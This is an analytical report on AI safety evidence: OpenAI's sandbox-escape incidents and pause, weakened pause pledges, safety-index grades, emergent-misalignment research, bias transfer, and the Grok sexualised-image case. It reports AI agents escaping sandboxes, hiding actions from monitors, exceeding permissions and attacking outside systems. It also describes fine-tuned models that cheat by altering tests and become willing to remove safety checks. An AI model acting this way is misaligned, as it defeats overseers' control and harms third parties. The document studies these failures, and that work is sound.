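Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the redesigned environments, which are meant to work offline. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate, according to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route.

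The outside reviewers METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a pilot review. Agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

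The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. If the report is right, this is stronger evidence than a short pause, because OpenAI withheld a whole product.

These decisions suggest that severe-harm programmes now have some real power inside OpenAI, but also that an embarrassing failure can change the company's behaviour more than a written threshold can. The framework either did not require monitoring of the July evaluations or did not ensure that it happened, and the rule changed only after the attack.

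### Promises to pause have become weaker

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops, a careless one may build the most capable model first. But every company can make the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody stops. A conditional pledge is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because the company itself judges how far ahead it is.

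The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time on terms that everyone can check. The proposals don't define what would start the pause or who would end it.

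OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a company can unilaterally stop some of its work for days or weeks. They are weak evidence about whether it could stop for many months, which would cost far more and give rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's change doesn't undo what the company did in 2025, and the company still requires safeguards for dangerous models. But it has removed the promise that would have mattered most if those safeguards proved inadequate.

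### Independent graders give no company better than a C+

The Future of Life Institute tries to compare companies' whole programmes in its index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for four of the categories.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
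|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

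The institute collected public documents, test results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey. Each reviewer then graded every category against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

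A company may also get a low grade because it did not answer the survey. The four companies that did not answer were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral objected that the method does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It publishes open models, and some safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The objection is fair for those safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a company could not publish a framework or run tests for dangerous abilities.

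The institute also takes sides on the issues it grades companies on. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on these without being any more dangerous. They are only two of the 37 indicators, though, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

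The grades are better for comparing what companies disclose and promise than for predicting accidents. OpenAI came first in risk assessment for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for three weeks. The reviewers could not have known this because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it, and OpenAI's own incident leaders still did not understand its importance a month later.

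## Does making a model safer in one respect change it in others?

Companies often give fairness, content policy and severe harms to separate teams, but those teams may all work on the same model. The same weights produce all of the model's answers, so training that changes what it says about weapons could also change how it describes women or replies to someone in distress. Experiments show that harmful training in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others. There is much less evidence that making a model fairer also makes it less dangerous, or the reverse, and the results differ between models.

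### Two tests for a connection

Two behaviours are connected inside a model if they partly depend on the same internal mechanism, so that training that changes one also changes the other. A safety measure can reduce two kinds of harm without any such connection. For example, if a company's reviewers read a sample of conversations and find both racist abuse and requests for nerve gas, their work may reduce both harms, but it doesn't change the model.

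Researchers can look for a connection with a transfer experiment, in which they train a model on one kind of harm and then measure others. They also need a control, usually a copy of the model given similar but harmless training, because almost any extra training can disturb a model's behaviour.

They can also compare many models and check whether those that score well on one kind of safety score well on another. Capability complicates this comparison. Suppose two safety scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with general capability, on a scale where 1 means that they rise together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. The two scores would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other even if nothing else connected them. A standard formula removes this effect:

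adjusted correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

A and B are the safety scores, C is capability, and r is the correlation between the two variables written after it. The adjusted figure is 0 if the safety scores have a correlation of 0.64, and about 0.44 if the correlation is 0.8.

A correlation doesn't show what caused it, even after adjustment. A developer that trains carefully against stereotypes may also train carefully against weapons requests, and its models would do well on both tests even if the two behaviours used separate mechanisms. Transfer experiments are better evidence about mechanisms, though most use artificial training data.

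### Bad code and bad advice make models malicious

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

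*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that in their controls neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. Security holes alone therefore can't explain the change, and the context that makes an answer look harmful or innocent seems to matter too.

OpenAI researchers then found the same effect well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Again with a model's help, they wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question, then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

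The researchers tested the copies with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An automated grader counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, one copy told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for a company that relies on people to spot bad training data.

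Earlier safety training gave GPT-4o little protection. A version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, but in those experiments the models without safety training became more misaligned than the others.

### One internal feature has a large effect

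To find out why, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features" that people can examine one at a time. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They then increased or decreased each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play one. Increasing it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious responses, and decreasing it suppressed such responses in the misaligned copies.

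The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters more likely to give such advice, along with their other bad habits. In one check that supports this explanation, artificially increasing the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o better at predicting the wrong advice and, for nearly all the sets of correct advice, worse at predicting the answers.

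This feature controls only some of what people mean by "unsafe". It increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase. Models trained on different bad data also had different mixtures of bad behaviour.

Training the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1% on the main test. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, so good behaviour can also transfer from one subject to another. But the copy repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. A company that looked only at the main test could therefore miss the original fault.

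### Cheating leads to deception that the main test misses

Real training is unlikely to contain thousands of deliberately dangerous answers. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, is a more realistic problem. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for example by changing the tests the code had to pass. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that learnt to cheat during reinforcement learning and was cheating about 80% of the time by the end.

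Both models scored 0% on the 44-question test. But compared with versions that had not learnt to cheat, they more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools they didn't have. They were also more willing to remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. This kind of transfer matters for loss of control, and a test for openly evil statements would miss it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a study of four open models, supports much of this account. Increasing a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the researchers could also use features to bring misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

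Starting with a better-behaved model doesn't seem to prevent fine-tuning from making it misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different initial training, one of which included extra text meant to encourage good behaviour. That model was much less misaligned before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

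### Does the transfer reach bias?

Training a model on insecure code probably also leads it to produce some openly hateful content. The OpenAI grader counted explicitly racist and sexist statements as misaligned, and when the researchers increased the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, some of its answers endorsed enslaving native populations and treating women as possessions. But the main score combines such statements with praise for murder or theft, so it doesn't show how often the training leads to racist ones.

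It provides even less evidence about unequal treatment. A model can avoid insults and still rank a woman's CV below a man's identical CV, just as models can show covert bias against a dialect. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, then ask both to rank the same matched CVs.

Experiments that made models less safe suggest that bias can get much worse with little change in their other behaviour. For *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about the equal treatment of men and women. The table shows the share of answers that an automated judge considered misaligned before and after this training.

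| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 3.4% → 51.1% |
| Privacy | 1.0% → 3.8% | 0.2% → 3.6% | 2.4% → 8.9% | 2.2% → 7.6% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% → 6.3% | 6.3% → 4.4% | 25.8% → 20.9% | 20.9% → 11.7% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.2% → 1.8% |

Answers about gender equality became far worse, but scores on the general test for emergent misalignment hardly changed, and physical safety improved in all four models, slightly in some and substantially in others. A developer could run a good general safety test after this training and see almost no sign of the sexism.

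The researchers designed the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates are probably higher than a company would see with ordinary data. In a similar experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the failures but did not remove them.

In the privacy experiment, adding examples about the affected subject reliably reduced the failures, but adding examples from a broad safety dataset did not, even with up to 4,000 of them, four times as many as caused the problem. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, training on good health advice repaired most of the damage from bad code. The difference makes sense if emergent misalignment changes the model's general character, while the animal-breeding data teaches it a reasonable habit that it then uses in the wrong place.

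### Preference training can improve one measure and worsen another

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested how training on people's preferences between answers affected four older models, the largest with about 7 billion adjustable weights. It used a public Anthropic dataset meant to encourage helpful and harmless answers. The models first learnt to imitate the preferred answers, then learnt from comparisons between preferred and rejected ones.

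On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions. They produced about as much toxic language as before, but became 25% less truthful and leaked 12% more private information. Their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%.

The data partly explain the toxicity result. Of the answers people preferred, 5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers therefore taught the models some toxic language, and later training that compared preferred with rejected answers taught them to avoid it.

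To measure bias, Li and colleagues gave each model 1,152 stereotyped statements and asked whether it agreed. The share it agreed with rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8, mostly during the imitation stage. They suspect that the models had learnt to agree with users in general. If so, the models might also have agreed with the opposite statements, which the test did not include. That would still be a fault, since it would confirm a prejudiced user's views, but it isn't the same as the model becoming more prejudiced in its own decisions.

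These results no longer describe commercial models, whose developers have since spent several more years working on the training data. The experiment still shows that "what people prefer" can combine several conflicting goals.

### Bias mitigation and safety training sometimes help each other

Some later attempts improved both. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on small datasets based on economic theories of choice. The resulting models did better on tests of social bias, jailbreak resistance and the handling of harmless requests, with no clear loss of factual accuracy. The training did not directly target any of these, so the improvements seem to have transferred from what the models learned about economic choice.

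*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less computation to run. In all three model families tested, models pruned with a method designed to limit bias gave fewer unsafe responses than models pruned with the usual method. Because both groups were pruned, the result doesn't show that reducing bias makes an unpruned model safer.

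Other results depend on the model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares fine-tuning methods that use little compute and finds that Google's Gemma became more biased as it became safer and more useful, while Mistral's model showed the opposite pattern. Even fine-tuning on harmless coding data reduced overall safety and increased one measure of bias. If the relationship changes direction between two models, a developer can't assume that another company's result applies to its own model.

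Reducing one kind of bias can worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and measured stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. Methods aimed at one kind of stereotype often changed the others too. "Fairness" is therefore probably too broad a category for asking whether it conflicts with safety.

Safety training may also hide a bias from the usual tests. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-trained models avoided stereotypes on tasks that looked like bias tests but still showed them on other tasks. Grok-4.1 gave mostly stereotyped answers on every task. The paper treats Grok as an example of a model without safety training and attributes the difference to that training. This is plausible, but Grok differs from the other models in many ways, so comparing one model before and after safety training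 would give stronger evidence.

### Which safety scores merely follow capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety scores measure anything beyond general capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A positive number in the table means more capable models tended to score as safer.

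| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral wrongs | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answers bias questions correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Does not favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Avoids stereotypes when the text does not give the answer | −0.37 |
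| Resists jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Three of the bias scores are only weakly related to capability, so companies can't expect larger models to solve the problem of bias. The very low figures in the last row are almost unavoidable, because a model that knows more science also knows more dangerous science. These figures measure what a model knows, and filters and refusals can still keep dangerous knowledge from users.

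Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present an improvement in capability as progress on safety. About half of the safety tests they examined could be used this way. The models they tested are old, but more recent research has found weak links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how likely AI agents are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

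*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of human-rights scenarios, shows a similar pattern in 15 newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding physical and social harm was 0.09 points lower.

### Tests of bias don't agree with one another

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to the 2024 study, ran 56 tests on 53 models and dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical results. It found a more basic problem, which is that models that did well on one bias test often did no better than others on the next. Two versions of the same test, one about race and one about gender, agreed more closely than two different tests of gender bias did, so a test's format influenced the ranking at least as much as the group it was about.

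Accuracy on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic uses, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. When a question doesn't say which of two people knows nothing about cars, a model may choose the woman because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that this benchmark often provides the only bias score companies report with a new commercial model. A company could therefore report less bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

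A model can score worse on a bias test because it has learned more about the world. In one test, the model must use details about a person, including race and gender, to guess whether they earn more than $50,000. A model that has learned more about real income inequality may show a larger gap between groups, although it has not necessarily become more prejudiced.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety tests and found that three underlying traits explained 77% of the variation. Strictness in refusing requests had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a moderate one with the third trait, the handling of harm that depends on context (0.65). Stricter models also refused more harmless requests.

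*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the second test of a connection, because it adjusts for scores on two knowledge tests. Among 19 models, those that declined harmful multi-step tasks also tended to resist jailbreaks, with an adjusted correlation of 0.72. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. The link is not very surprising, since both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. In seven models, the researchers also saw an apparent conflict between declining harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless records of an agent's actions (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they had results for 18 models.

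Neither of the last two studies includes a bias test, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability when they compared different kinds of test. These studies therefore can't show whether fairer models are also better at preventing severe harm after adjusting for general ability. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could make a first attempt by adjusting each score for general ability and then comparing bias with refusal. The result would still depend heavily on which bias test they chose.

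### Shared mechanisms and shared benefits

The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest for broad malice. Bad examples in one subject can cause it, and good examples in another can largely undo it. Conflicts also occur, but the results for Gemma and Mistral's model are a good reason not to expect a fixed trade-off between fairness and safety. Truthfulness and refusal look nearly independent across models. Bias falls between these cases, because hateful statements probably share a mechanism with other malice, while unfair treatment can change without affecting a general safety score.

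A company can protect the public from several kinds of harm at once, even if no shared mechanism in the model connects them. The developer that supplies the imagined jobs website could rerun its tests for bias, self-harm and weapons after each round of training. These tests would show whether the model had started to favour men's CVs or help with weapons, whatever the cause.

Changing a shared mechanism may also bring only a limited benefit. Reducing the toxic persona feature could stop a model from insulting women and praising murder but leave the gap in job suggestions unchanged. It might also do little to stop a skilled attacker who asks politely for one technical step at a time.

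## Do everyday harms and severe harms share causes in the world?

A model's bias and the help it gives with weapons could share a cause outside the model even if they have nothing in common inside it. Researchers have suggested three links between everyday and severe harms, though a catastrophe could happen without any of them. Everyday harms might accumulate until institutions fail, they might leave society less able to cope with other dangers, or one badly run company might cause both kinds of harm. The third link is the easiest to check against real incidents, but there is still little evidence for it.

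### Small harms that add up

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control of the resources it needs. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which the damage builds up in roughly four steps:

1. Separate AI systems cause local damage, such as faked news, stolen data or lost jobs.
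2. The damage spreads between parts of society, for example when distrust of the news becomes distrust of elections.
3. The problems make one another worse. A government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, then respond with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes so fragile that a fairly small shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

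This is a thought experiment, supported by comparisons with other connected systems. One failed power station can bring down much of a grid, and one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. These cases show that small failures can spread, but not that today's AI harms are adding up. Kasirzadeh also compares the process to climate change, but each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to a total that scientists can measure, and there is no such total for biased loan decisions and deepfakes. Some harms also lead to lawsuits or new laws that make a repeat less likely.

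One objection to the hypothesis is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic only partly supports this reply, because it spread everywhere but most economies and governments recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is more realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But the hypothesis is hard to test until researchers can say where the thresholds are, because if society doesn't collapse, supporters can always say that the threshold lies further ahead.

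The scenario also includes a severe harm, a cyberattack that blacks out three continents. This would be a disaster even in a fair and trusting society. The smaller harms mainly explain why people can't recover from it, which is closer to the second link.

### A society that copes less well

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more limited claim that current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, though it may not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to build or use more dangerous weapons.

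Their clearest case is a pandemic. Recommender systems promote posts that provoke strong emotions, including false ones. Some people then stop trusting health officials and refuse masks, quarantine or vaccines, so the disease kills more people. A simple formula shows why this could matter:

annual risk of catastrophe = probability of a dangerous outbreak × probability that the response fails

Suppose the chance of a dangerous outbreak is 1% a year and the response would fail 10% of the time. The annual risk of an outbreak with a failed response is 0.1%. If distrust raises the failure rate to 20%, that risk doubles to 0.2%, although an outbreak is no more likely.

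The evidence for individual steps is better here than for accumulation. For example, false claims about COVID-19 circulated widely on social media. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much of this the algorithms caused, or how many people behaved differently as a result. They also say they are not trying to weigh AI's harms against its benefits. They mention that AI that predicts the shape of proteins might help someone design a pathogen, but similar tools might also help researchers design a vaccine, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the risk.

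Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's own diagram includes a direct line from present AI to biological risk. A small group that used a model to make a pathogen would not need a divided public or a biased algorithm. Loss of control can be just as direct. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited software flaws and used exposed passwords, and public distrust played no part. Reducing everyday harms is therefore not enough to prevent severe ones, though it might still reduce deaths after a pathogen escapes.

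This link also applies to some everyday harms much more than others. The diagram shows seven kinds of connection, including arms races, surveillance, corporate lobbying and effects on public information, but none starts with discrimination in hiring or lending. Patients whom a hospital's algorithm has treated unfairly might reasonably distrust the hospital's advice in an epidemic, but the paper offers no evidence that they would.

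### One weak company, two kinds of harm

The third link is competition between the companies that make models. It puts managers under pressure to release a model quickly, so they shorten the tests or leave out some of the monitoring. The faults they miss can lead the same model to give one user dangerous advice about self-harm and help another with a cyberattack. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe part of this process when they warn that an AI arms race could reward companies for cutting corners on safety.

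The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that poor monitoring can lead to a serious near miss, but it covers only one kind of harm. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on both current harms and existential safety, and the same three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) got the best grades in both. This could be because some companies are better run. But it could also be because the same reviewers gave both sets of grades, and a company that publishes little can lose marks in every category.

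A company can also be careful about one harm and careless about another. OpenAI had detailed tests for conversations about self-harm, yet it ran its July cyber evaluations without its main monitoring system. Different teams do this work, and a weakness in one may not affect the other. Severe harms can also happen when a company is well run. A careful developer can miss a flaw that nobody knows about, and a criminal can misuse an open model after its developer can no longer control it.

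### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network, X. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that from late December 2025, users flooded this account with requests to alter photos of real women and children. They asked Grok to remove clothes, add bikinis or put people in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly.

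Three groups estimated the scale of Grok's sexualized images. The New York Times reviewed Grok's posts over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled the images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. AI Forensics looked at posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

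| Group | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images from nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from 11 days | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | Images from a set of 50,000 posts, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of the people appeared to be 18 or younger |

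The groups counted different things. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised", according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not examine the users' requests or the original photos, or establish whether the people in them had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show adults who requested them.

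CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children must come from only about 101 images, because each image in its sample represents about 231 others. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes about people's ages could change it more, because CCDH used AI to help classify the images. Even 19,000 such images in less than two weeks would be a very large number.

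Several safeguards were missing or ineffective. Grok did not reliably refuse to undress real people, and no effective check stopped the images before Grok posted them. X was also slow to restrict the feature. The surge of these images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and X imposed no restrictions until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. At first X only limited the feature to paying users. It restricted the feature further on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people.

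The missing safeguards may have allowed other harms too. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in the images, about a third of them politicians. Its researcher, Paul Bouchaud, saw no guardrails against images that could serve as propaganda. One weak image policy can therefore expose a private person to sexual abuse and a politician to disinformation, though both are failures of content policy.

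### What regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that the regulator would examine whether X had reassessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, prevented and removed illegal images, and used effective age checks. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the service blocked.

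Later in January, the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission asked whether X had assessed Grok's risks and sent it a report before adding Grok's features, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia also took action. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks.

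These investigations moved far more slowly than the images spread. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Commission's case as an open test of whether the EU could enforce its law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week, and Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of the ones it had.

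The regulators' questions about risk assessment are directly relevant to the third link. If X added a powerful feature without assessing it first, its weakness was in how it releases products, not just in one image filter. That remains an allegation until the regulators reach a decision. X has had other problems with content, though. In October, Ofcom said it had serious concerns about how X removed illegal hate and terrorist material, despite faster responses, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

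### Does the failure predict anything about severe harms?

How strongly one failure predicts another depends on how often the two occur at the same companies. Suppose 30% of developers have poor controls against severe harm. If a failure like Grok's is twice as likely at those developers as at the rest, seeing one raises the probability that a developer has poor controls from 30% to 46%. If it is five times as likely, the probability rises to 68%. If it is equally likely in both groups, the probability stays at 30%. There is no good measurement of this ratio.

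X's slow response is the best reason to think the ratio is above one. The images were public and journalists were writing about them, yet X took eight days to impose its first restriction. A company that reacts slowly to a problem everyone can see may do worse with one hidden in its own systems. But slow responses are not limited to companies with poor records on everyday harm. OpenAI had much more detailed content tests than xAI had published, and it still took nine days to recognise its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face.

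The companies may also have failed for different reasons. Musk shared bikini pictures himself, which suggests that the company's leaders saw permissive images as part of Grok's appeal. If so, the failure came at least partly from a choice about what to allow. No developer has a similar commercial reason to let its chatbot explain how to make nerve gas, so a company could be lax about sexual images and strict about weapons.

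Other evidence about xAI doesn't settle the question. Its release reports scored zero on all the everyday harms in the study by Reuel and colleagues, which covered models released before the Grok image scandal. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company failing grades on both current harms and existential safety, but they did so months after the scandal became news, so the two grades are not independent evidence of a connection.

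The Grok case is therefore moderate evidence about how quickly Musk's companies restrict a popular product, but weak evidence about how xAI tests for weapons risks. Outsiders could investigate the second question directly by giving Grok and its rivals the same dangerous requests. They could also compare how long each company takes to stop different kinds of incident.

### What incident databases can show

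An incident database collects reports of harm involving AI, usually with details of the system, the company and the people affected. A single entry can include several harms that occurred together, as the Grok entry does with child protection, privacy and abuse directed mostly at women. Researchers could also use a database to check whether companies with many everyday incidents later have more near misses, as long as they adjust for how widely people use each company's products.

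But errors can enter as people repeat a story. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, describes all of the roughly 3 million images as non-consensual, which CCDH had not established. Vergnolle refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although CCDH's figure was a central estimate of sexualised images that probably showed children. Both changes make a terrible incident sound more precisely documented than it was.

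News coverage can also make unrelated harms look connected. Suppose that, among 10,000 faulty AI products, one in ten has a privacy problem and one in ten has a bias problem. If the two are unrelated, 100 products have both problems and 900 have each problem alone. Journalists report 10% of the cases with one problem but 50% of those with both, because these make a better story. A database built from their reports then has 90 cases with only a privacy problem, 90 with only a bias problem and 50 with both. Of its 140 privacy cases, 36% also involve bias, compared with 10% among all the products with a privacy problem.

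Public databases miss some incidents. Job applicants seldom know when a biased tool has rejected them, so discrimination is probably badly underreported. Companies can also keep near misses private. In early July 2026, a public database could have included the Grok images, but not the OpenAI agents that had been reaching the internet since May. No AI-caused pandemic or similar catastrophe has been confirmed, so databases can't yet show whether everyday failures lead to severe ones. Companies' internal logs would be better evidence if they included near misses of every kind and outsiders could examine them.

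### Separate researchers do not mean separate harms

AI ethics and safety researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach one another within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

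The division is less complete than the first figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by keywords and called authors "mixed" if their papers used terms from both the safety and ethics lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller define a same-group collaboration as one between two safety authors or two ethics authors, so it is not clear how they treat mixed authors.

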